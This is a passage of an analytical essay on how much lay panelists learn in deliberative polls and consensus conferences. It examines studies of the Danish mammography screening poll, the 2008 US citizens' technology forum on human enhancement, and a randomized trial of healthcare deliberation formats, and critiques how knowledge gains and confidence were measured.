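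Jensen and colleagues accepted a fairly wide range of answers to the numerical questions: 8 to 14 per 1,000 for each of the two death rates and for overdiagnosis, and 100 to 200 for false positives. The fact sheet contained the figures, and many panelists probably had it within reach because they took part from home. A panelist who got all nine conceptual questions right and all four numerical ones wrong would still have counted among the 56 percent with a high level of knowledge.

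Part of the gap between the conceptual and numerical scores comes from the question format. Six of the conceptual questions were true-false statements, all of them true, so a panelist who agreed with everything would have got all six right. Guessing a number correctly is much harder. But the standard correction for guessing only lowers the final score on the statement about unnecessary treatment from 91 to 82 percent, still far above any of the numerical scores. A general habit of agreeing also can't explain why so few panelists agreed with that statement at recruitment.

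The wording of the question may partly explain the low score on false positives. *Mammography screening* (Jensen, Hansen and colleagues, 2025), a second paper on the same poll, lists the answer options. Two of them describe a mammogram followed by further tests that reveal no cancer. In one, the mammogram looks abnormal, and in the other it "shows breast cancer". A panelist who understood false positives could still pick the wrong one, at least in the English translation.

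The mistakes about how to measure the benefit of screening are more worrying. The correct answer was the reduction in deaths, and one wrong answer was how long women live with a diagnosis. Suppose a woman will die of breast cancer at 70 whatever her doctors do. If she first notices a lump at 66, she lives four years with the diagnosis. If screening finds the cancer at 62, she lives eight years with it, so her survival after diagnosis doubles but she lives no longer. When a question described this idea, 86 percent of panelists knew why extra years as a patient can be a harm. Only 73 percent chose the right measure of benefit, so at least 13 percent answered the first question correctly but did not apply the idea to the second.

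### Why the missing numbers matter

Suppose that inviting 1,000 women to screening for 20 years prevents four deaths and causes ten overdiagnoses and 150 false alarms. *Effect of information about the benefits and harms of mammography* (Pérez-Lacasta, Martínez-Alonso and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate close to the first figure, one death prevented for every 235 women invited. The other two figures fall within the ranges that the Danish researchers accepted. Reasonable people can disagree about whether such a programme is worthwhile. Hardly anyone would reject a programme that saved 40 lives for every overdiagnosis, and many would reject one that caused 40 overdiagnoses for every life saved. A panelist who knows only that screening saves some women and harms others cannot tell these three programmes apart. Jurors face a similar problem with DNA evidence, whose weight can depend heavily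 on how rare a match is.

A panelist could have scored full marks on the Danish test without knowing the size of the benefit, which is the difference between the death rates with and without screening, because the test accepted the same range of answers for both rates. Someone who wrote 14 deaths without screening and 8 with it, and so believed that screening saves six women, would have earned the same two points as someone who wrote 8 and 14 and so believed that it kills six.

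The second paper compares panelists' recommendations with their own stated standards. Panelists said how many deaths screening would have to prevent among 1,000 women for them to accept continuing it, and how many overdiagnoses they would accept for each life saved. The share whose recommendation matched both answers rose from 21 percent at recruitment to 40 percent after the deliberation.

That majority probably overstates the confusion. Jensen and colleagues counted support for screening as matching if a panelist was satisfied with five or fewer deaths prevented and would accept at least 20 overdiagnoses. They counted opposition as matching if she demanded at least 20 deaths prevented and would accept no more than five overdiagnoses. A panelist who was satisfied with one death prevented but would accept only five overdiagnoses fitted neither description, so whatever she recommended counted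 as a mismatch. Yet her position is coherent: if screening prevents four deaths and causes ten overdiagnoses, or 2.5 for each life saved, it meets both of her standards and she should want it to continue.

How much panelists learned also did little to predict whether they changed their minds. Strong support for continuing the programme fell from 72 percent at recruitment to 55 percent after the video, recovered to 65 percent after the deliberation and stood at 58 percent a month later. The correlation between a panelist's knowledge gain and the change in her recommendation was 0.03, practically zero. Jensen and colleagues conclude that people do not simply use knowledge as an instrument for reaching a recommendation. That may be right, but the correlation only reflects differences between panelists. If the video taught nearly everyone that overdiagnosis exists, and this made the whole panel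 more cautious, the correlation could still be close to zero. Panelists who already knew a lot at recruitment had almost five times the odds of becoming more sceptical, but with so few people that estimate is very uncertain.

### Not knowing and believing something false

At recruitment, 85 percent of the 84 panelists failed to recognise that screening leads to unnecessary treatment. Some must have answered "don't know" and others must have believed it never happens, but the published scores, like those from Manchester, do not separate ignorance from misconception.

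*Crowd-figure-pictograms improve women's knowledge about mammography screening* (Reder and Thygesen, 2018) reports the full range of answers from 528 women at the University of Sheffield. When asked how many of 2,000 women screened regularly for ten years would be treated for breast cancer unnecessarily, 16 percent chose the correct range of 5 to 12, 18 percent said they didn't know, and 26 percent answered "none". The last answer is a misconception about whether unnecessary treatment happens at all.

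Errors about the benefit were much larger. The correct answer for deaths avoided was 1 to 4, and under 3 percent chose it. About 20 percent didn't know, and 78 percent chose a range that was too high. The researchers had encouraged participants to give their best guess, so many of these answers were not firm beliefs, but they were higher than random guessing would produce. If everyone who gave an answer had picked one of the eight ranges at random, about 40 percent of all the women would have chosen one of the top four, which begin at 34 deaths avoided. The actual figure was 65 percent. Most of the women already had a strong impression that screening saves many lives, and a panel drawn from such people starts out with a shared error.

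Reading corrected a good part of this. Women who read a text with the numbers went from 0.7 to 2.7 correct answers on the five numerical questions, and those who also saw the numbers drawn as crowds of little people went from 0.5 to 2.9. A control group that read the text without numbers reached only 0.8. These women did much better than the Danish panelists, but they were university students and staff, chose among ranges instead of writing a number, and took the test in the same session as the reading.

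Results are poorer when people are tested later. Pérez-Lacasta and colleagues sent Spanish women either a detailed leaflet on the benefits and harms of screening or the usual leaflet, which did not mention harms, and planned to test them two to four weeks later. They counted a choice as informed if a woman knew enough, including some of the numbers, and her intention about screening matched her attitude toward it. Among women who got the detailed leaflet, 23.2 percent met this standard, compared with 0.5 percent of those who got the usual one. About 82 percent of each group intended to be screened.

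*A dynamic web-based decision aid to improve informed choice* describes an Italian trial in which women who used a detailed online guide were more likely to know about overdiagnosis than women who read a standard brochure (38 percent against 25 percent), but less likely to estimate correctly how often it happens (20 percent against 26 percent). In both groups, nearly everyone knew that screening is for healthy women.

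Organisers can address a misconception directly if they know about it in advance. The Danish video began with common misunderstandings, including the belief that every cancer progresses and causes symptoms. The share of the 84 who knew that some breast cancers never cause illness then rose from 55 to 93 percent, one of the highest final scores on the test. A panel on a new technology may not have this advantage, because nobody has yet surveyed the public's misconceptions about it.

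### How discussion corrects errors and spreads them

Sunstein and Hastie (2008) argue in *Four Failures of Deliberating Groups* that deliberation can amplify members' mistakes rather than correct them. Suppose the first speaker in a group of eight confidently but wrongly says that a false positive is a cancer that the X-ray missed. The second vaguely remembers something different but assumes she is mistaken and says nothing. The third has heard one explanation and no objection, so he repeats it. Sunstein and Hastie call this a cascade. Groups also tend to spend their time on what everyone already knows, so a fact that only one member remembers may never come up. Sunstein and Hastie conclude that many groups do no better than their average member, and some do worse.

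This can happen even among people with professional training. In the 61 online forums described in *Utilizing deliberative engagement for identifying implementation strategy priorities* (2023), dental staff discussing a clinical guideline sometimes spread misleading claims about it and the evidence for it. The facilitators were experts in running discussions, not in dentistry, and the organisers could not have kept a content expert on hand for eight months of meetings. The Danish poll had experts to answer questions in the joint sessions, but schoolteachers led the small groups. A group would probably not have asked the experts about a false claim that all its members accepted.

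Discussion can also correct numerical errors. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, had 500 people answer estimation questions alone and then discuss some of the questions in online chats of four. The groups' agreed answers had an average error about 39 percent lower than the average of their members' first guesses. Groups that broke a problem into parts tended to do best. To estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, for instance, people might compare it to a building of 100 storeys at 3.5 metres each and get 350 metres, which is 26 metres too high. In a second experiment, groups told to work this way were more accurate than groups told to combine their initial guesses.

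A lay panelist who has forgotten a number on the fact sheet could sometimes work it out from other figures they know. For example, Danish women can have at least ten screenings between 50 and 69. If about 15 in 1,000 women get a false alarm each time (an invented figure), up to 150 in 1,000 will have at least one over 20 years. This method is of little use for the number of deaths prevented, because researchers can only learn that from trials and statistics that lay people don't know from memory.

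A better group answer does not guarantee that the members have learned it. In *Adolescents show collective intelligence* (2018), the group's consensus was more accurate than the first individual estimate for 96 of 147 participants. When participants answered individually again after the discussion, only 76 improved on their first estimate, about what chance would produce. By contrast, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found that participants' later individual answers improved more on questions they had discussed than on the rest. The research reviewed in *Deliberation in Guesstimation* (2025) suggests that discussion helps when the members who know more are also more confident and contribute more to the group's answer.

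### Feeling informed

Confidence is often a poor guide to knowledge. After the Danish poll, 80 percent of panelists felt the video had prepared them to form an opinion on screening, but no more than about a third could give any one of the four numbers. Some may have felt prepared because they saw the question as one of values. But psychologists have found several reasons why people overrate their knowledge of something they have just studied.

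The best known is the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people with little skill or knowledge tend to overestimate themselves. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) notes that some of this is regression to the mean, and that researchers disagree about how much. The lowest scorers on a test include many who were unlucky that day, and whose estimates of their own ability will look too high even if they are accurate.

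Studies of people who have just begun to learn are more relevant to lay panels, because panelists who have watched a video and talked for a day are at much the same stage. In *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), participants learned by trial and error to diagnose invented "zombie diseases" from their symptoms. They were not overconfident at first, but after a few cases they formed theories full of errors, and their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy. Similarly, *Learning More Than You Can Know* (2025) found that students who had taken an introductory finance course claimed more familiarity with made-up finance terms than students in a comparison course.

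In a related error, people often think they can explain how something works until someone asks them to. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024) describes the original experiments, by Rozenblit and Keil. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation for four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. People also overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, of film plots, or of procedures such as cooking pasta. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again in three studies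 with 607 people.

One likely cause is that people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. Similarly, a panelist may know that screening "finds cancer early" and feel that she understands it, without seeing how early detection can lead to the treatment of a harmless tumour. Videos may make this worse. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (2022), learners are especially prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains a thing to them, because they assume that if they can follow what happens on the surface, they also understand the underlying mechanism.

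These experiments tested individuals, often on household objects, rather than panelists who had spent a day questioning experts. Deliberation might weaken the illusion, since a panelist who has to explain overdiagnosis to seven other people may discover that she can't. But the illusion might remain if the group only discusses whether screening is worth it. Organisers could make panelists more likely to notice what they can't explain by asking each of them, before the experts arrive, to write half a page on how screening can harm a woman who feels well. Those who got stuck would then know what to ask the experts.

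## Learning in consensus conferences and citizens' technology forums

Members of a consensus conference study for longer than participants in most deliberative polls and choose what to ask the experts, so they might understand more. Few researchers have tested this, and a single panel of 16 is too small for most statistical analysis. In March 2008, American researchers partly solved the sample-size problem by running six panels at once on the same subject and giving them all the same test.

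### The National Citizens' Technology Forum

The forum's subject was human enhancement, the use of technology to give people abilities they would not otherwise have, for example through implants that link a brain to a computer. It concentrated on four fields that researchers expected to converge: nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC). Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, reports that more than 350 people applied and the organisers selected 89. They met in panels of 9 to 15 people in Atlanta, Berkeley, Madison, Tempe, Golden in Colorado and Durham in New Hampshire.

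Each panelist received a 61-page briefing, written in plain language and vetted by experts, and was paid $500 at the end. The panels met in person for an opening weekend, joined nine two-hour online sessions with the other cities over the following weeks, and met again for a closing weekend to write their reports. *Beyond Engagement Exercises* (Powell, Delborne and Colin, 2011) reports that each of the four in-person days lasted six to seven hours with breaks. The whole process therefore took 42 to 46 hours, about four times as long as the sessions in Manchester.

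Panelists answered six multiple-choice questions online before the first meeting and again soon after they had finished their reports. Among the 71 who took both tests, the average rose from 3.97 correct answers to 5.27. Powell, Colin and colleagues (2010), in *Imagining Ordinary Citizens?*, give the percentage of correct answers on four of the questions, with the Madison panel listed separately:

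| Question | Madison | Other five cities |
|---|---|---|
| What nanotechnology refers to | 87 → 100 | 72 → 91 |
| What nanoscience is | 67 → 93 | 57 → 76 |
| What a transhumanist is | 60 → 86 | 56 → 85 |
| What NBIC is | 67 → 100 | 61 → 93 |

These percentages cover everyone who took each test, 86 people before and 68 after, so dropout may account for some of the change. All four questions were about the meaning of terms. (A transhumanist favours using technology to extend human abilities.) One of the other two questions was about technologies such as those that connect brains to computers, and the other asked which of several developments "is expected to occur in the near future". A panelist could get full marks without being able to explain how an implant reads signals from a brain or knowing how often implants fail.

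### Giving credit for confidence

After each question, panelists also said how confident they were of their answer or admitted that they had guessed. Cobb used these replies to build a second index, which runs from −6 to +12:

| | Guessed | Confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Two panelists who each answer four of six questions correctly score the same on the simple index, but their weighted scores can differ. A panelist who is very confident of her four correct answers and admits to guessing the other two earns 8 points. One who guessed his four correct answers and is confident of his two wrong ones gets −2. The weighted index thus separates misconception from ignorance, which the Manchester scoring could not do.

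The panelists' average on this index rose from 3.72 to 8.96. Cobb points out that it more than doubled, while the simple index rose only modestly, and concludes that deliberation affected learning more deeply than a count of right answers reveals. The doubling is partly an accident of where the scale has its zero. Counted from the lowest possible score, −6, the same rise is from 9.72 to 14.96, or 54 percent. As a share of the possible improvement, the two gains are almost identical:

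$$g_{\text{simple}} = \frac{5.27 - 3.97}{6 - 3.97} = 0.64 \qquad g_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{8.96 - 3.72}{12 - 3.72} = 0.63$$

The weighted gain looks larger when divided by the spread of the scores. Cohen's d, calculated from the standard deviations Cobb reports, is 0.97 for the simple index and 1.55 for the weighted one.

His averages do show that panelists became surer of what they got right. Before the forum, a correct answer earned an average of between 0.94 and 1.45 points, depending on how many wrong answers were penalized. Afterwards it earned between 1.70 and 1.84, which means that panelists were very confident of at least 70 percent of their correct answers. Dropping misconceptions can explain at most 2.03 of the 5.24 points gained, because panelists gave an average of 2.03 wrong answers at the start and each lost them no more than one point.

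The scoring counts greater confidence as greater knowledge, which is debatable. A panelist who answers all six questions correctly but tentatively scores 6, and she scores 12 if she gives the same answers very confidently a month later. Her confidence may have grown because she checked her understanding with the experts, or only because she had heard terms like "transhumanist" many times. Beginners easily become overconfident, so the second explanation is plausible.

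The scoring rule would also need to change for any test on which people wanted a high score. If p is a panelist's chance of being right, claiming to be very confident earns her 2p − (1 − p) points on average. This is positive whenever p is above one third, so she should claim great confidence even in some answers she thinks are probably wrong. Panelists in the forum had no obvious reason to do this, but jurors or officials whose competence was in question might.

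### How far to trust the gain

The test had a strong ceiling effect. It had only six questions, and the panelists knew about two-thirds of the answers before the first meeting. By the end, at least a quarter of them must have answered all six correctly, since the average score could not otherwise have reached 5.27.

The study had no control group. Cobb calls the design quasi-experimental and notes that anticipating the forum, or talking about it with friends, may also have affected panelists. They had also seen the questions before. A month of ordinary life is unlikely to have taught many Americans what a transhumanist is, so the forum probably caused much of the gain. It is unknown how much came from the briefing and how much from deliberation.

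Dropout alone could not create a gain, because Cobb compared only people who took both tests. Four of the 89 never came to the first meeting and another 12 did not complete the second test. Those without a second test were disproportionately wealthy and highly educated, and all but two were white. They might have gained more or less than those who stayed, but the remaining group was somewhat more like the general public than the one the organisers had selected.

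Some panelists were not really laypeople. The organisers' handbook excluded anyone employed by a business involved with the technologies, yet Powell and colleagues found 14 panelists who said they were. One panelist considered herself a transhumanist, and another had nanotechnology-based implants. In Madison, three of the 15 worked in related fields, and a fourth was a journalist who had interviewed leading experts on the risks of nanotechnology for a long article the summer before. But 58 percent of all panelists had heard nothing or just a little about nanotechnology when they arrived.

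Laurent (2009), in *Replicating participatory devices*, makes the more basic objection that a test of this kind assumes a settled body of facts, already set out in the organisers' briefing, and defines learning as absorbing them. This is harmless when the question is what "nanoscience" means. It matters more when the question is what will happen in the near future, because the right answer depends on whose expectations one accepts. The forum's briefing included three scenarios of future technologies, which the scenarios' developers described as plausible futures, not predictions. A panelist who had learned enough to doubt the experts' timetable could lose a point for doing so.

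### Knowledge and opinions

At the start of the month, 55 percent of panelists had no opinion on whether the risks of using nanotechnology for human enhancement outweighed the benefits. By the end, only 3 percent had none. The share who thought the risks were greater rose by 22 percentage points, and the share who thought the benefits were greater rose by 23. Opposition to implants that would send information directly from one person's brain to another's grew from 30 to 51 percent, and opposition to bionic eyes that can zoom grew from 14 to 36 percent. Support for implants that detect disease early stayed at 89 percent.

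Cobb found that neither knowledge index explained panelists' opinions or the changes in them. He offers two possible explanations. The first is that the facts on the test may have had no logical bearing on the opinions. Knowing how often surgeons have to remove bionic eyes might give someone a reason to oppose them, but knowing what a transhumanist is would not. The second is that people may form opinions on such matters for reasons other than facts. At the end, 64 percent of panelists thought the government should guarantee access to enhancements, a view about fairness that someone could hold regardless of their test score.

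Cobb considers the poor match between test and opinions the likelier explanation, partly because he found little sign that panelists had given in to the majority. If they had, each panel's average should have moved further toward the side it started on, and its members' opinions should have become more alike. On risks and benefits, the average moved that way in only one of the six panels, and opinions became more varied in five. On how hopeful people felt, four panels did move in the predicted direction, but only slightly. With 6 to 14 usable answers per panel, these comparisons could detect only large shifts, and they could not detect deference to an expert or a facilitator. Cobb suspects that people feel less pressure to conform when they had no strong views on the subject.

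The absence of a link may also be partly statistical. With 71 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.23 to reach the usual threshold of significance, and so many panelists finished near the top of the six-point scale that their scores varied little. The study could therefore have missed a weak relationship. But the Danish screening poll, which used a longer and harder test, also found practically no correlation between knowledge gains and changes of opinion. Cobb recommends that future tests contain more questions, chosen because their answers ought to affect the opinions under study.

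### What happened in the sessions

Panelists interacted with experts for much less than the full 18 hours online because only some of them could type in any one session. The rest watched the exchanges and occasionally answered a poll, so Powell, Delborne and Colin conclude that panelists experienced most of the online deliberation as observers. In interviews, most of the participants they studied strongly criticized the exchanges as chaotic and said that some of their key questions went unaddressed.

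Laurent, who interviewed organisers and read the transcripts, adds that many of the inactive panelists did not bother to read the screen, and that the discussion became a series of unrelated and often repetitive dialogues. When some panelists wanted to know about the health effects of nanomaterials, the moderators quickly reminded them that the topic was human enhancement, not toxicity, even though the panel was judging devices that would be placed inside people's bodies. In one city, panelists asked each other about existing nanotechnology regulation while an organiser who knew the answers stayed silent for fear of biasing them. Organisers elsewhere did answer such questions, so the six panels did not all have the same help.

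Not every member really took part. One facilitator told Laurent about a man who she thought had come for the money. She said he was "high half of the time", talked about aliens and went back to sleep. She tried to draw him in but eventually gave up.

The interviews in Madison nevertheless revealed learning that the test had missed. One woman had begun the forum with full marks on the knowledge questions, so her score could not rise. She told interviewers both before and after the forum that she was fairly uncertain about the risks, but her reason changed. At first she said the whole field was uncharted territory. By the end she thought the risks depended on whether public or private research came to dominate, because private companies would look for profit. She had moved from a general doubt to a claim about causes that someone could check. Another panelist had learned that nanomaterials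 might harm the environment and worried that people "won't be able to see these little buggers as we inhale them". She understood that there was a hazard and why exposure would be hard to notice. Her remark does not show how large she thought the hazard was, or whether she knew why a very small particle might be more harmful than a bigger one of the same material.

### What panelists could explain and what they asked

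The first American consensus conference took place near Boston in April 1997 and dealt with telecommunications and the future of democracy. Fifteen panelists spent two weekends preparing, listened to 16 experts and wrote a four-page statement. For *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel*, Guston (1998) had his students telephone the participants seven to nine months later, and they reached 14 of the panelists. Nine said they had learned "a lot" or "some" about telecommunications, and one self-described "geek" reported learning nothing.

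Guston found it striking that panelists hardly ever mentioned a technical fact on its own when they described what they had learned. One had learned what a "cookie" is, the small file by which a website recognises a returning visitor, and immediately connected it to privacy. Another talked about material that crosses political borders on the internet. All 14 had followed the subject since, four had gone online and two had enrolled in computer classes. Remembering the point of a technical term more than half a year later is better evidence of understanding than a multiple-choice answer on the last day. But panelists chose these examples themselves, and an interviewer who asks people what they learned will not hear about their misunderstandings.

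People who watched the panel were even more impressed. One said the panelists had "gained an amazing sophistication in thinking". According to the Co-Intelligence Institute, a group that promotes such panels, Richard Sclove, one of the organisers, thought the panelists ended up knowing more about telecommunications than the average member of Congress who votes on it. That may be true, since members of Congress vote on hundreds of subjects, but Sclove had a stake in the panel's success and cites no test of either group.

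Powell and Kleinman (2008), in *Building citizen capacities for participation in nanotechnology decision-making*, interviewed members of an earlier consensus conference on nanotechnology about how it had affected their knowledge and their sense of being able to take part in such issues. They conclude that these conferences may empower citizens by improving their perceived abilities, even where they have little influence on policy. The 2008 forum measured a similar feeling with four survey items about political competence. The average score, on a scale from 4 to 20, rose only from 14.51 to 15.26, while panelists' confidence about the six facts rose far more.

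The questions lay people ask experts also provide evidence of their understanding, without relying on their own assessment of it. *Dialogue on Nanotech* describes a related format, a series of eight evening sessions at the University of South Carolina in autumn 2005 in which members of the public questioned scientists and other scholars. It counts 36 technical questions and 52 social ones, such as whether nanotechnology would benefit only a few. Medicine attracted more questions than any other topic. Simple questions became rarer over the weeks. At the first session someone asked whether all atoms are the same size, and at the last someone suggested that a nanoscale particle accelerator would be a very good one "due to increased surface area".

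That last remark is mistaken, although the organisers cite it as a sign of growing sophistication. Small particles are useful as catalysts because they have a lot of surface for their weight, and chemical reactions happen at surfaces. An accelerator pushes charged particles with electric fields, so the energy they reach depends on the strength of the field and the distance over which it acts, and extra surface does not help. The participant had learned a true and important idea but applied it where it is irrelevant, and would probably have correctly answered a multiple-choice question on why nanoparticles behave differently. The speakers who addressed the participants found them well informed and reasonable, but were bothered by their continuing interest in nanobots and "grey goo", the fear that tiny self-copying machines could consume everything around them.

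Dutch researchers made the most systematic attempt to measure learning in a single conference. *Effects of participation* (Mayer, de Vries and Geurts, 1996) presents their quasi-experimental evaluation of a consensus conference on human genetics research. Guston, citing their work from 1995, reports that they found learning in the audience as well as the panel. If people learn by watching a panel question its experts, some of the learning in these conferences requires neither panel membership nor deliberation.

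### A joint report and its individual authors

Most people judge a consensus conference by its report. In November 2006, a panel of 16 presented its conclusions on nanotechnology in food, cosmetics and textiles to representatives of German politics and industry associations. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) had begun with about 6,000 randomly selected people, according to its *Consumer Conference on Nanotechnology in Foods, Cosmetics and Textiles*. BfR's *Consumer conference on the perception of nanotechnology* summarises the panel's finding that the foreseeable benefits in cosmetics and textiles clearly outweighed the potential risks. For example, nanoparticles in sunscreen could improve protection against ultraviolet light and so help to stem the rise in skin cancer.

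All 16 members stayed to the end of the three weekends, and BfR regards the panel's conclusions and constructive group work as confirmation that lay people can acquire knowledge systematically and weigh it up. The sunscreen argument is coherent, but its two steps rest on different evidence. Physics can establish whether the particles block more ultraviolet light, but whether there will be less skin cancer also depends on behavior, since people with a better sunscreen may stay in the sun longer. A member who understood the argument could explain how that would affect the second step, but the sentence would read the same if members had agreed to it without being able to explain this.

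The British conference on plant biotechnology in 1994 had a panel of similar size. Its members included a road sweeper, an airline pilot, a retired engineer and a student preparing for school-leaving exams, according to the Open University's *Consensus conferences*. A joint report from such a group shows that its members could work together, but it cannot show whether the road sweeper understood the genetics as well as the engineer did.

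A competent report requires that someone on the panel understand each point and that no one who disagrees object strongly enough to block it. Different members can understand different passages, and facilitators and experts may help with the wording. Cobb describes the six reports of the 2008 forum as "solid evidence that thoughtful learning took place", which is reasonable as a claim about the groups, but one of those groups included the man who slept through the discussions. In Madison, 2 of the 14 members who took the final test still could not say what a transhumanist is, even though they had just helped write recommendations on human enhancement.

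The rule that everyone must agree offers some protection against a panel endorsing text that its members do not understand. A member who finds a passage baffling can refuse to accept it until someone explains it, which a poll participant cannot do. Members who are tired, shy or fond of the others may not use that power on the last afternoon. The rule can also make a panel look less knowledgeable than it is, because members may leave out a point they understand but could not agree on.

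The 1997 panel had this kind of dispute with one of its own advisers. A member of the steering committee told Guston he had learned from the experts that there was no evidence that computers in schools improve learning, yet the panel had "joined the rush to hardwire every school". He thought this was a waste of money. Guston suggests several possible explanations. The panelists may have missed the lack of evidence, or they may have known about it and wanted computers in schools for another reason, such as giving poor children the same access as rich ones. They may have set a different standard of evidence, or the choice of experts may have been slanted.

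The procedure made it harder for panelists to sort this out. In the Danish model, the panel questions all the experts together, but many experts in Boston could not stay for this, mainly because there was no money to pay them. Sclove, in *Telecommunications and the future of democracy*, calls this omission unfortunate because cross-examination lets panelists play experts off against each other and so deepen their own knowledge. We cannot tell from the four-page statement whether the panelists had missed the evidence or had weighed it and wanted computers anyway. An interviewer could have found out by asking each panelist separately what the experts had said about computers and learning, and what evidence would have changed their recommendation.

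## How understanding varies with time, material and the breadth of the subject

The 2008 technology forum lasted far longer than the Manchester poll and its members scored higher at the end, but they took a different test on a different subject. To measure the effect of extra time, researchers have to give the same test on the same subject to panels that meet for different lengths of time. Carman, Mallery and colleagues (2015), in *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare*, did this in a randomized trial with 1,338 people in four parts of the United States.

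### Two hours and twenty hours

The panels considered whether patients and doctors should be free to make any treatment decision regardless of the medical evidence, or whether society should sometimes set limits. Everyone received the same plain-language reading on medical research, the quality of care and its cost. A control group of 377 people only read it, which took about an hour. The other 961 also joined one of four kinds of panel. The table covers those who took the same seven-question test before and after.

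| Format | Hours | Contact with experts | People tested | Before | After | Gain | Adjusted gain beyond reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 1 | None | 347 | 39.8% | 47.9% | 8.1 | |
| Brief deliberation, in person | 2 | None | 272 | 39.6% | 52.2% | 12.5 | 4 |
| Online deliberative poll | 5 | Recorded answers from three | 251 | 36.6% | 47.4% | 10.7 | 0 |
| Community deliberation, in person and online | 6 | Message board with two | 263 | 39.3% | 50.9% | 11.6 | 3 |
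| Citizens' panel, in person | 20 | Talks by seven, with questions | 96 | 36.1% | 53.3% | 17.2 | 7 |

The gains are in percentage points. The last column compares each format with the reading group after adjusting for starting scores, location and personal characteristics.

Panelists who deliberated for 20 hours gained 4.7 points more than those who deliberated for two, which is a third of a question on this test. After the adjustment, the difference is 3 points, or a fifth of a question. Each adjusted figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could easily produce a difference this large. The trial therefore gives no good evidence that panelists learned more facts in 20 hours than in two.

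Both of these formats did significantly better than reading alone, while the 5-hour and 6-hour formats did not. Carman and colleagues tested each format only against the reading group, and they caution that these results do not compare the formats with each other, so the results do not show that two hours in a room are better than five online. The gain was 12.3 points for the four formats together and 8.1 points for reading alone. The adjusted effect they report for this comparison, 0.14 (14 points), equals the sum of the four effects in the last column, and the average of those effects is 3.5 points.

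The trial was also too small to rank the formats. The researchers designed it to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between any one format and the reading group, reasoning that sponsors would not pay for a smaller effect. If individual scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points, which is common on a seven-question test, even the longest format's 7-point effect was only about a third of a standard deviation. The 98 people who attended the 20-hour format were in only about four panels, so one unusually good facilitator could have raised the average.

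Randomization was imperfect too. Recruits had to be willing to join at least two of the four formats, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the formats they had accepted. Everyone on a 20-hour panel had therefore been willing to give up two and a half days, but some people in the 2-hour groups had not. The reading group took some late recruits after the panels had filled up, and it had a different mix of incomes, ethnic groups and insurance coverage, which the researchers corrected for with weights. Dropout was also lower in the reading group, where 91 percent of the people assigned took part, compared with 68 to 75 percent in the other formats.

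The formats also differed in nearly every respect besides hours. The 20-hour panels met seven experts and worked through five case studies, including one on the overuse of antibiotics and the spread of resistant bacteria, while the 2-hour groups met no experts and discussed one case. If participants in the longest format did learn more, the reason could be the experts, the cases, the live meetings or the time.

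All the scores stayed low. The questions covered facts that the researchers and their expert advisers considered necessary for meaningful deliberation, and the reading contained the answers. After 20 hours the average panelist still got more than three of the seven questions wrong. The test left out most of what the panels learned from the experts and the additional case studies, so the scores may understate the benefit of the extra hours. One sign of this is that only the 20-hour panels moved toward the view that evidence should take precedence over the preferences of doctors and patients. They may have understood the case for evidence better, or the seven experts, whom only these panels heard, may simply have persuaded them.

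### What the briefing materials change

Better materials might raise test scores more than extra hours do. In a series of American classroom experiments, university students studied nanotechnology over a semester in an exercise modelled on public deliberation. Some read a text that put the arguments for and against side by side, and others read one arranged by topic. The researchers expected the first version to work better, because earlier studies had found that people remember more from texts that compare and contrast. Some students' texts also included prompts to evaluate the material critically, while others' included only requests for feedback.

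Neither change affected how many factual questions the students got right. The prompts did change how some of them felt. In two experiments, students who received critical-thinking prompts reported reading more conscientiously, and the more conscientious readers felt that they knew more. The researchers found no such indirect effect on the test scores. (Courts have tried comparable aids for jurors, such as letting them take notes.)

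In a later experiment, students who received a less balanced text did not appear to learn less either. A good score therefore doesn't show whether the briefing was balanced.

All these texts were fairly clear and carefully prepared, so the experiments cannot show that a muddled one would work as well. The researchers also kept the test questions most sensitive to change and dropped those that nearly everyone could answer at the start or that hardly anyone learned. That is a sensible way to compare two texts, but it exaggerates how much students absorbed from either. On one question that worked badly, students had to pick out current areas of research from five options. For three of the options, few students answered correctly at first and even fewer did later.

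The content of a text seems to matter more than its arrangement. The University of Turku's *Citizens' Jury Statement Increased Readers' Knowledge of the Issue* describes a field experiment using a lay panel's statement on forests in Lapland. People who read the full statement gained factual knowledge, while a news story about the panel generally had no such effect and in some respects reinforced false beliefs. The participants were ordinary readers rather than panelists, but panelists also read the news between meetings when a process lasts weeks.

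In *Knowledge gain and attitude change during a deliberative poll*, Herman and Ignácz examined whether people learn more when answers are easier to find in the briefing brochure. They studied a 2008 poll on unemployment in the Kaposvár region of Hungary. The 108 participants answered nine multiple-choice questions in May, again when they arrived for a weekend in June, and again when it ended. The brochure answered three questions clearly, answered three in wording that made the answer hard to extract, and gave the answers to the other three in long lists. Participants gained slightly more on the answers in lists (from 1.01 to 1.31 correct out of three) than on the clear ones (0.91 to 1.16), and hardly anything on the ones that were hard to extract. Ease of finding the answer therefore explains little. Two of the answers in lists were the names of local places, which people from the region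 could have learned in conversation.

It mattered more whether the answer was a number. On the four questions with answers in words, the average score rose from 38 to 50 percent. On the five with percentage answers, it rose only from 23 to 26 percent, about the score expected from guessing at random among the four options. The Danish screening poll had a similar gap between words and numbers, although remembering a place name is not conceptual knowledge. The organisers may be partly responsible, because their brochure gave employment rates for 2008 when the questions concerned 2006, and for another question it gave a figure for the county instead of the region. Participants who studied the brochure carefully could therefore have remembered the wrong number.

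### Reading, questioning experts and discussing

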